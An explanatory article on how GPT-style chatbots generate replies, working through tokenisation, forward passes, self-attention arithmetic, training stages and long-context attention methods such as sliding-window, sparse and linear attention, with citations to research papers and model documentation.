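# Self-attention and in-context learning: how GPT-style chatbots work and what that says about their behaviour

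## What happens when a chatbot writes a reply?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers messages using a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is a network design from 2017, and its central operation, self-attention, moves information from one word of a text to another. Large transformers also show in-context learning. If a message contains a few worked examples of a task, or just a description of it, the model can usually do the task without further training.

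AI safety researchers want to know how far self-attention and in-context learning allow anyone to predict what a chatbot will do. Both depend on what the program does between the user pressing "send" and the answer being complete, and a simple sum is enough to show this process. OpenAI's (2025) developer guide sets out the exact text format of gpt-oss, a pair of chat models that anyone can download and run. Its running example is the question "What is 2 + 2?"

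### One continuous text

The model receives a chat as a single text, although the screen shows two parties taking turns. Software builds this text by joining the messages in order and adding markers. A user's message begins with an opening marker, followed by the role name "user". A second marker separates that label from the user's words, and a third closes the message. The software then adds a new opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues the text from there.

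In a real chat, other messages that users usually do not see come before the question. For gpt-oss, a system message begins "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". It also includes the current date, the date the model's training data ends, and a line on how much reasoning to do. Another message contains the product developer's instructions, such as to use a friendly tone.

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, stresses that chat models are still programs that continue a text. If the software omits the final "assistant" label, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it. Developers can also make use of this by writing the first few characters of the reply themselves, which the model then continues. The markers are a convention that each model learned in training. Two chat models built on the same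 original, Mistral-7B, use different ones, and Hugging Face says either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set.

### Tokens and vectors

A network calculates with numbers, so the software first converts the text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a fixed number in a list. The answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, numbered 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Number 17 is the digit 2, 659 is a plus sign with the space before it, and 220 is a space by itself. A common word is often one token, while a rare name may take several. The role markers are tokens too.

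These numbers are labels that carry no information about meaning, so the model replaces each one with a vector, which is a list of numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the vectors in both models are 2,880 numbers long. If the vectors had only two numbers, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.2), "dog" (0.8, 0.3) and "seven" (0.1, 0.9). Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors, so what the network has learned about cats will partly carry over to dogs.

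These vectors are among the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. The list for gpt-oss has 201,088 possible tokens, each with a vector of 2,880 numbers, for a total of about 579 million weights. That is about 0.5% of the 116.8 billion weights in the larger gpt-oss model.

### One forward pass, one token

A forward pass is one run of the text through the network. The vector for "2" starts out the same whether the digit belongs to a sum, a date or a street address. The vectors then go through a series of layers, 36 in gpt-oss-120b. In each layer, self-attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second block works on every position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the last position reflects much of the preceding text.

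The model uses that last vector to calculate a score for each of the 201,088 tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. These probabilities are the only output of a forward pass. After "2 + 2 = ", for example, the token "4" might get 98 percent, "5" half a percent, and all the other tokens together the remaining 1.5 percent (these figures are invented).

The software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance of being picked, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Sampling is one reason why the same question can get different replies. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the network again. This repeats until the model produces a special token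 that means "stop".

The answer to the sum took 36 rounds of this. Leaving aside any system message, the question and its markers make up 14 tokens, so the first pass processed 14 tokens and the last processed 49. In practice the software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recalculating them, which saves work without altering the method. The user sees only eight of the 36 new tokens. Ten are markers and labels, and the other 18 spell out a short note that comes before the answer: "User asks: 'What is 2 + 2?' Simple arithmetic. Provide answer."

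### The model reads its own output

That note is an example of the reasoning that many current chatbots write before they answer. It seems unnecessary for a sum like this one, but it matters a great deal on harder questions because each forward pass starts with only the text so far and the same weights. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, every later pass can use it.

OpenAI tested how much it helps a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Post-training taught the gpt-oss models to reason at greater length when the system message sets a higher level, with words such as "Reasoning: high". On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b got 50.4 percent right at the low setting, 80.0 percent at medium and 92.5 percent at high, with the same weights each time. The smaller gpt-oss model wrote more than 20,000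 tokens of reasoning on average before answering such problems. Written reasoning can also make an answer worse, because a slip in an early step, or an unlucky draw, becomes part of the text from which the model continues.

Suppose the user then asks, "What about 9 / 2?", which makes little sense without the earlier messages. The software combines the first question, the first answer and the new message in order, and the model reads the whole text from the start. The software leaves out the earlier reasoning, because OpenAI tells developers to drop it once the model has given a final answer, unless the reasoning led to the use of an outside tool. On the second turn, gpt-oss therefore has its old answer but not the reasoning behind it, so if a user asks it to explain that answer, it writes a new explanation. Anthropic's current Claude models, by contrast, keep their earlier reasoning by default,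 according to the company's documentation page *Context windows*.

A model's context is all the text it can read when it predicts the next token. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the context can hold. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of English. The window is 131,072 tokens for gpt-oss and a million for current Claude models. Anthropic compares it to a "working memory". Instructions, earlier messages, attached documents and the reply in progress, including its reasoning, all take up room in the window. When a conversation is about to outgrow it, the software has to make space, for example by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary. The model then works from whatever is left.

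### How the weights got their values

Training a model begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The network reads an enormous body of text and, at every position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then adjusts all the weights very slightly to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Six years later, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) described a model pretrained on about 12 trillion, forty times as many.

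The measure of success is the loss, which tells how badly the model predicted the actual next token. It depends only on the probability that the model had given to that token, and researchers usually express it in nats:

| Probability given to the actual next token | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 37% | 1 |
| 14% | 2 |
| 5% | 3 |
| 1 in 201,088 (a blind guess among gpt-oss's tokens) | 12.2 |

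The loss on a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, with the minus sign removed, so each additional nat means a probability about 2.7 times smaller. The loss for a long text is the average over its tokens. Small differences in this average can matter, because a model whose average loss is 0.1 lower typically gives the right token about 1.1 times as much probability at each step.

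In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues tested the model on LAMBADA, where it has to predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without having read the whole passage. When GPT-3 saw only the passage, its loss was about 1.10 nats, equivalent to giving the right word a one in three chance. They then recast the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put several solved examples before each passage. The loss fell to about 0.65 nats, equivalent to roughly an even chance. (The paper reports perplexities of 3.00 and 1.92, and the losses are their natural logarithms.) The examples made it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word, and the model's weights did not change between the two tests.

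Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text of every kind and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as on an exam sheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI has published the entire process for one family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a base model first on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training program makes the rewarded ones more likely. In this way they made two kinds of chatbot from one base model, one that writes out its reasoning first and one that replies directly.

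Most of the training time goes into the first stage. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, pretraining took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine. But the stages are no longer fully separate. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the later part of pretraining, so the base model had already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training began.

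### What a conversation can change

A model's weights stay fixed after a company releases it. Deployed models learn nothing from the people who talk to them, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. A company may collect feedback and separately train a new version on it, but that version's weights are also fixed once it is released. Correcting a chatbot often improves its answers for the rest of the chat because the correction is in the context, but a new chat begins without it.

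Some products can greet returning users by name or recall a project from last month because their software stores such facts outside the model and copies the relevant ones into the context. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, compares Claude's memory to a file attachment that the model can consult, and the model itself to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes.

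Search results arrive in a similar way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes the names of a weather function and the city, then a token that causes the software to pause the loop. The software calls the function and adds the result, "sunny, 20 degrees", to the text as a new message. Then the loop resumes, and the model writes its answer with that message in its context. The network itself never accesses the internet. When the software fetches a web page, the page becomes part of the same text as the user's request, with little more than role markers to distinguish them.

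*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes these arrangements by where new information ends up. It may stay in the context, where it is lost when the session ends, or go into an outside store that lasts longer. Both methods are widely used and leave the weights unchanged. Researchers are still working on a third, which puts the information into the weights themselves. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a model with 27 billion weights that can alter them. They tested it by damaging the model and letting it repair the fault. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day see the paper as a turning point. Two users of the same chatbot now share the same weights, so their conversations differ only in the text and in the random choice of words. If chatbots could alter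 their own weights, those users could end up with different models.

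## How does self-attention work?

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a token's starting vector, which is the same in every text, to a dictionary entry that lists all the senses of a word. The surrounding words determine which sense applies. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "river" shows that "bank" means a riverside, whereas "road" would suggest a financial institution. Pronouns depend even more on other words, since the starting vector of "she" contains nothing about who she is.

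In a transformer, self-attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. Without it, the network would have to predict each token from only the one before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that such a network could at best learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

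### The problem with recurrent networks

Before 2017, most networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and uses each one to update a vector that summarizes the text so far. Information about the first token can therefore reach the fiftieth only if it survives 49 updates.

In the usual neural translation system, one recurrent network compressed an English sentence into a single vector, and another wrote the French from that vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) shows what this did to a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The translation began well but ended with French words that mean "depending on his state of health".

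They fixed this by keeping a vector for every English word. Before writing each French word, the new system weighted these vectors and averaged them. The BLEU score on the test sentences rose from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. Quality also stopped falling as sentences got longer, even at 50 words or more.

These translators still contained recurrent networks, and so did the language models of the time. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested language models built from LSTMs, a widely used kind of recurrent network, by removing distant text. On average, removing everything more than about 200 tokens back barely changed their predictions, so the models had hardly been using it.

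*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped recurrence and relied on self-attention. In self-attention, positions in a text use information from other positions in the same text, however far away, whereas in the 2014 translator a French text used information from an English one.

### One attention head, step by step

The working unit of self-attention is the attention head. It performs the same calculation at every position in the text, beginning with three short vectors that it makes from each token's current vector:

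- The query describes what the head should search for on behalf of this token.
- The key describes what other tokens can find this token by.
- The value is the information that this token passes on.

A token's query, key and value are all computed from its vector using learned weights. To get one number of the query, the program multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. If "cat" has the vector (0.9, 0.2) and the weights are 2 and −1, the result is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Each number in the query, key and value has its own set of weights. In GPT-3, each head turns a vector of 12,288 numbers into a query, a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which takes about 4.7 million weights.

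Suppose a head processes the text "Mary met John. She" using queries and keys of only four numbers, which stand for a person, an action, female and the past, in that order. "She" has the query (2, 0, 2, 0), in effect a search for a female person. "Mary" has the key (1, 0, 1, 0), "John" has (1, 0, 0, 0) and "met" has (0, 1, 0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the full stop and "She" itself, which would also take part.

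The head first calculates how well the query matches each key. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives their dot product. For "Mary" this is 2×1 + 0×0 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 4. For "John" it is 2, and for "met" it is 0.

Next, the head divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The keys here have four entries, so it divides by 2. Softmax then turns the scores into the weights for the average, which are positive and add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, here 11.11.

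| Token | Match score | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights determine how much of each value goes into the output. Let the value of "Mary" be (10, 0, 0), that of "John" (0, 10, 0) and that of "met" (0, 0, 10). The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up:

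0.67 × (10, 0, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 0, 10) = (6.7, 2.4, 0.9)

This output goes to the position of "She", which now carries mostly information from "Mary", with some from "John" and a little from "met".

If the last word were "He", its query might be (2, 0, −2, 0), a search for a person who is not female. The keys and values would stay the same, but the scaled scores would be 0 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "met". "John" would then get a weight of 0.58, and the other two words would get 0.21 each.

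Vaswani and colleagues write the whole calculation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The head scores every query against every key, divides the scores by the square root of d, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values.

The division matters because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. For vectors of 128 random numbers around 1 in size, scores typically differ by about 11, the square root of 128. Without scaling, a difference of 11 would give one token about 60,000 times the weight of another. The head would in effect choose a single token, and small changes to its parameters would barely alter the result, so the training program would get almost no information about how to adjust them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that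 this was why unscaled versions did badly with long vectors.

A blend is often more useful than a single choice. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of translating "the man" into French as "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun, so the system needs both English words to choose "l'".

Training determines what a head responds to, without a programmer specifying it. The weights that produce queries, keys and values start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the model's other weights, to lower the loss. The numbers in a real query rarely have meanings as clear as "person" or "female", but some heads do develop that link pronouns to nouns. Uszkoreit shows one in a model that translated English into French. The model was given two almost identical sentences, with "it" referring to an animal in one and a street in the other. The head's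 weights on the two nouns shifted accordingly, and the model produced the right French pronoun both times, which Google Translate did not do at the time. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output in general.

### Earlier tokens only

In a chatbot, a head can use only the current token and earlier ones. The program enforces this with a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

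The mask is needed because the network has to predict the next token at every position during training. Without it, the network could copy the answer from the next position and would learn nothing about predicting text.

Uszkoreit's translation model read the English sentence about the river without a mask, so the vector for "bank" could take in information from "river". In a chatbot, the mask prevents this because "river" comes after "bank", so the vector at "bank" stays ambiguous. The network has to combine the two words at "river" or later. Similarly, when a user puts a question after a long document, the question doesn't change the document's vectors, only what later positions take from them.

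The same rule lets the software store the keys and values from earlier forward passes and reuse them, because later tokens cannot change them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that, under this rule, attention never brings the first token information from any other token, although every later token can draw on it.

### Word order

In the example, "Mary met John" and "John met Mary" would give the same match scores and the same output at "She". A transformer therefore needs some other way to represent word order.

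Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each token's starting vector, with numbers that depend only on the token's position. They took the numbers from waves of different lengths, the shortest of which repeats about every six positions and the longest about every 63,000. The short waves distinguish neighbouring positions and the long waves distinguish distant ones, rather like the fast and slow hands of a clock. When they had the model learn the position vectors during training instead, its translations were almost exactly as good.

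Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match score reflects how far apart two tokens are. With any form of position information, a head can also specialise in certain distances. In single-layer transformers, Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that gave much more weight to tokens at certain distances, including one that drew on the current or previous token.

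### Many heads at once

A single head gives each position only one set of weights, and the resulting average can hold only a limited amount of information. The next word after "She" may depend on her name, the tense of the story and the tone of the passage, so each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own weights.

Vaswani and colleagues tested how much multiple heads help by varying their number while keeping the amount of computation the same. On English-to-German translation, a model with eight heads scored 25.8 BLEU, and one with a single large head scored 24.9. A model with 32 very small heads scored 25.4, so using too many heads also lowers the score slightly.

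Within a head, the query and key determine where information comes from, and the value determines what information moves. Elhage and colleagues found that this division can produce predictable mistakes. Suppose a head helps a model complete "keep it in mind" and "keep the wolves at bay". At both "in" and "at", the head attends to the earlier "keep", whose value should make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But the value of "keep" is the same whichever word attends to it, so the head raises the probability of both endings in both places. As a result, the model gives too much probability to "keep it in bay" and "keep the wolves at mind".

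The researchers often saw such errors in the weights of one-layer models. They expected the errors to be at least partly hidden in larger models, where other heads and layers can compensate, but they did not measure how much.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward layers

A head's output is much shorter than the token's main vector (128 numbers versus 12,288 in GPT-3). Another set of learned weights expands the output to full length, and the program adds it to the main vector instead of replacing it. If the vector for "She" were (1, 0, 0) and the head's output were (6.7, 2.4, 0.9), with no expanding needed, the sum would be (7.7, 2.4, 0.9).

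Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every position has one, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no calculation of its own. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. Space in the vector appears to be scarce, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network specialise in clearing out earlier results.

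The second block, called the feed-forward layer, comes after the heads. At each position, it multiplies the vector by learned weights to produce a list of numbers about four times as long, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second set of learned weights to return to the original length. (Newer models use a smoother rule for the middle step.) Like the heads, the layer adds its result to the residual stream.

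By setting negative numbers to zero, the layer can respond to some conditions and ignore others. One of its numbers might be the first entry of the vector minus the second, minus 3. For the head's output at "She", this gives 6.7 − 2.4 − 3 = 1.3, which signals that the pronoun refers to Mary. The output for "He" would be (2.1, 5.8, 2.1), and the same calculation gives −6.7, which the layer sets to zero. This turns an uncertain blend of two people into something closer to a yes or no.

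Leaving aside the vectors for tokens and positions, about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer are in its feed-forward layers rather than its attention layers, according to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For GPT-3, that is roughly 116 billion of 174 billion weights. The feed-forward layers are also harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they studied, partly because they had had much less success in explaining them.

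### Layer upon layer

Heads in the first layer can use only the tokens themselves and their positions. From the second layer on, the residual stream also contains the information earlier heads have gathered, so the queries, keys and values depend on that information too.

Suppose the story continues with "She thanked him". A head in an early layer copies information about Mary to the position of "She". In a later layer, a head at "thanked" attends to "She" and so receives the information about Mary, even though it gives the name itself no weight.

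Results from earlier layers can also change where a later head gets its information. For example, one head might record at each position which token came just before. A later head can then find the token that followed "Mary", which it couldn't do by matching the separate words alone. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, appear only in models with at least two layers of attention.

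GPT-3 shows how far this stacking had gone by 2020. It has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total.

| | Larger 2017 transformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 for reading, 6 for writing | 96 |
| Heads working in parallel | 16 | 96 |
| Numbers in a token's vector | 1,024 | 12,288 |
| Numbers in a query or key | 64 | 128 |
| Numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer | 4,096 | 49,152 |
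| Weights | 213 million | 175 billion |

The 2017 model had separate stacks of layers for reading the original sentence and for writing the translation. GPT-3 and most current language models have just one stack, which handles the user's text and the model's own in the same way. GPT-3 also changed the plain design by alternating layers that use full attention with layers whose attention covers only part of the text, mostly nearby tokens.

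Brown and colleagues chose the exact dimensions, including the number 96, mainly so that the work would divide efficiently among their chips. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's shape makes little difference when the total number of weights stays the same. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

### Why transformers could grow

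Vaswani and colleagues tested their design mainly on translation. The larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. The best earlier score was 26.4, from a combination of several networks that had taken more than three times as much computation to train. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training.

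Translating single sentences is a narrow test, and the scores alone gave little reason to expect a model like GPT-3. The design had two other advantages, which mattered more as texts grew longer and models larger.

Self-attention can connect distant tokens in as few steps as nearby ones. A recurrent network needs about 1,000 updates to carry information between tokens 1,000 positions apart, while an attention head can connect them directly within one layer. The shorter path also makes training easier, because training adjusts the weights by tracing errors back along the path that the information took. This makes it easier for a network to learn, for example, that a name on the first page helps to predict a word on the third.

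The other advantage is parallel training. A recurrent network has to finish token 499 before it can process token 500, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text together. Because of the mask, each position provides a separate prediction to learn from, so a text that filled GPT-3's context window gave 2,048 predictions in a single pass. GPT-3's 96 layers still have to run one after another, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. A chatbot can also process a prompt in parallel, although it has to write its reply one token at a time. The drawback is that the number of query and key pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so very long texts take a lot of computation.

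Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers as language models on the same data. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a text as well as the transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less accurately, as one would expect if the transformers' advantage came from direct access to distant tokens.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with the amount of computation. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that the factor was about 77 at the amounts of computation used in 2017. The combined saving from several later refinements to the transformer hardly changed with scale.

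The exact factors are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million weights, and they acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with the careful tuning that transformers have received for years. Recurrent designs have also improved since, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that one of them performs better relative to transformers as the training texts get longer.

### What "attention" means here

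In a transformer, "attention" refers to a set of weights for an average, though the word suggests a mind concentrating on something. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the term in passing, remarking that their weighted average "implements a mechanism of attention", and used the drier term "alignment" for much of their paper.

Psychologists use the word "attention" for several things, including alertness and the selection of what to look at. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, sees the flexible control of limited resources as their common core, and argues that self-attention has less in common with this than the 2014 translator did. Self-attention has no recurrence and no separate signals for current goals, both of which brains rely on. The nearest parallel Lindsay finds is priming, in which one stimulus affects how people process the next. For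 example, people recognise the word "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". A chatbot's instructions can affect its attention weights, but only as tokens in the text, through the same queries and keys as everything else.

Some researchers see useful parallels with people. Attention weights and eye movements can both show how processing is distributed over a sentence, but *Through the Looking Glass* warns against taking the comparison literally, since eye movements are physical behaviour that depends on eyesight and the reader's aims. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) suggest that small columns of tissue in the cerebral cortex may do something similar to matching queries with keys. They offer this as a hypothesis about how the brain routes information, and do not claim that the cortex carries out the transformer's equations. Even if they are right,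 that would not show that a chatbot is aware of anything.

A large attention weight doesn't always mean that a token is important. Because softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to that head. In most trained models, much of it goes to the first token, which is often only a marker for the start of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer.

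Attending heavily to the first token seems to be useful. If every head mixed in information from other tokens in every layer, the vectors at different positions would become too similar. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an uninformative token is effectively switched off, which slows this loss of variety. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found a strong form of this habit in 80 percent of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta.

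*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B direct their attention. About 60 percent went to the first token and a few others that serve the same purpose. Half of the rest went to the current token and those near it. Even so, nearly half of the heads were mainly useful for fetching information from further back in the text.

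## How much text can a chatbot use, and how reliably?

Context windows have grown from a few pages of English in GPT-3 to a million tokens, enough for several long novels. The size of the window limits how much text a model can take in, but doesn't indicate how likely the model is to use a particular sentence on page 400. Windows this large depend on changes to self-attention, because the standard form needs a great deal of computation for long texts.

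### Why long texts are costly

In full attention, the standard form, each head compares every token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. A text of four tokens takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons. A text that fills GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens takes about 2.1 million, and a text of one million tokens takes about 500 billion. These counts are for a single head in a single layer. The million-token text is about 490 times as long as the GPT-3 text but takes about 240,000 times as many comparisons. Researchers call this growth quadratic because doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, so doubling the text only doubles their work.

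Long texts also need a lot of memory, because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. In GPT-3, each of the 9,216 heads produces a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. That is about 2.4 million numbers per token, or 4.7 megabytes at two bytes per number. A full window takes up nearly 10 gigabytes, and a million tokens would take up 4.7 terabytes. Each conversation needs its own store, and with full attention the chips have to read the whole store again for every token they add.

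Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. If GPT-3's 96 heads per layer shared eight sets, the store of keys and values would shrink to a twelfth of its size. It would still grow with every token, and the number of comparisons would stay the same.

### Sliding windows

The simplest remedy is to let each token attend only to a sliding window of the most recent tokens, for example the last 128. In a text of a million tokens, a head then makes about 128 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. The software can also delete keys and values once they have left the window.

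Information can still travel further than 128 tokens, because each layer passes on what earlier layers have gathered. In a model with 36 such layers, it could in theory travel 36 × 128 = 4,608 tokens. But it can be lost at any step, much as in a recurrent network, and no head can look up an exact name or number outside its window.

Early versions also failed abruptly once the first few tokens had dropped out of the window, because many heads put their surplus attention on those tokens. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* that keeping the first four tokens permanently available fixes this.

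### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of the whole text but uses only a small selection of them for each new token. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the version in MiniMax-M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It works in four steps:

1. The program divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. Small additional heads compare the current token with every earlier one, and each block gets the score of its best-matching token.
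3. The program selects 16 blocks with high scores, always including the block that contains the current token.
4. The main heads perform ordinary attention on the selected blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens.

In a million-token text, the main heads therefore attend to about 0.2 percent of the tokens at each step. The additional heads still attend to all of them, but are so small that the total attention computation per token falls by a factor of 28. Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion weights this way, and it did about as well on benchmarks as one with full attention.

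The weak point is the selection. If the additional heads give a low score to the block that contains an important instruction, the main heads can't use that instruction at that step. The software keeps the block, so they may still use it for the next token. The additional heads learn to imitate the main heads' attention weights, but after a warm-up period, training compares the two only on the selected blocks, so it doesn't directly correct the additional heads for wrongly skipping a block.

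The Chinese company DeepSeek combines selection with compression. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, using a learned weighted average, and then select the entries that best match the query. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens unmerged in a sliding window. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the storage of its predecessor. However, merging can blur details such as the exact digits of an account number.

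DeepSeek went further three months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that storage had become a main bottleneck because of agents, which are chatbots that carry out long tasks with tools and accumulate search results, code and error messages. In the new model, several layers share stored entries, and each number in them takes four bits. The part of the store that grows with the text needs 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. Producing one more token takes only a quarter more computation after a million tokens than after 4,000.

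### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a memory of fixed size. Suppose that keys have two numbers and values have one. "Mary" has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and "John" has the key (0, 1) and the value 20. The head multiplies each key by its value and adds up the results:

10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1) = (10, 20)

These two numbers are the whole memory. To look up Mary, the head uses the query (1, 0) and gets her value, 1 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 10. The example leaves out a division that makes the weights add up to 1. The method needs a simpler match score than the one in softmax so that the head can combine keys and values before it has the query.

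A third person, Anna, has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 50, which adds (30, 40) to the memory and changes it to (40, 60). The same query for Mary now returns 40 instead of 10, because Anna's key overlaps with Mary's. Full attention would have stored the three entries separately, so a strong enough query could still have singled out Mary. Real memories are much larger than two numbers, and newer versions of linear attention manage them better, but any memory of fixed size eventually runs short of room.

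When a model compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, each new token takes the same amount of computation, whether it is the hundredth or the millionth. The drawback, as with the old translation networks that squeezed a sentence into one vector, is that the model has to select what to keep before the user asks a question.

Sliding windows and linear attention both limit the store to a fixed size, and Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tested which loses less. They took models that other researchers had converted to linear attention by training them on a further 20 million to 100 billion tokens. They compared these with the original models, which they did not retrain, changing only the mask so that each token could attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent.

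Limiting Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to a 64-token window barely lowered its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 72.5 to 71.8 percent. The best linear conversion scored 71.5. But on school maths problems, for which the model has to write out a solution, the same window cut accuracy from 50.8 to 2.7 percent, probably because much of the question had left the window before the model finished its solution. A 512-token window brought accuracy back to 49.2 percent. The six other tests evidently require too little context to reveal this damage.

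The researchers also hid a piece of information in texts of about 4,000 tokens. Llama with full attention found it at least 99.8 percent of the time. With a 512-token window, it succeeded at most 23 percent of the time, and the linear conversions did worse, at most 17 percent. The sliding window usually did better than the linear conversions, but both were far worse than full attention at finding a detail far back in the text. On these tasks, the comparison did not include models trained with linear attention from the start or models that keep full attention in some layers.

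### Mixed designs in current models

Many current models are hybrids. Most of their layers use a form of attention that needs less computation, and the rest use a more thorough form that can retrieve exact details.

The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) reports in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (2026) that MiniMax changed the type of attention in its models three times. The company first trained a model of about 15 billion weights with only linear attention, and it performed almost as well as an ordinary transformer. Larger versions had trouble finding exact details in long texts, so MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, has one layer of full attention after every seven linear ones. The company later found that this hybrid was worse than full attention at multi-step reasoning, a weakness its earlier benchmarks had not shown. Engineers could fix the problem in small experiments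 but couldn't rule out others like it, so MiniMax-M2 went back to full attention. With M3, in June 2026, the company moved to sparse attention because agents had made full attention too expensive.

This is a news site's account of one company's history, but it should interest anyone who relies on benchmarks. A form of attention that uses less computation can pass all the existing tests and still weaken an ability that nobody has measured.

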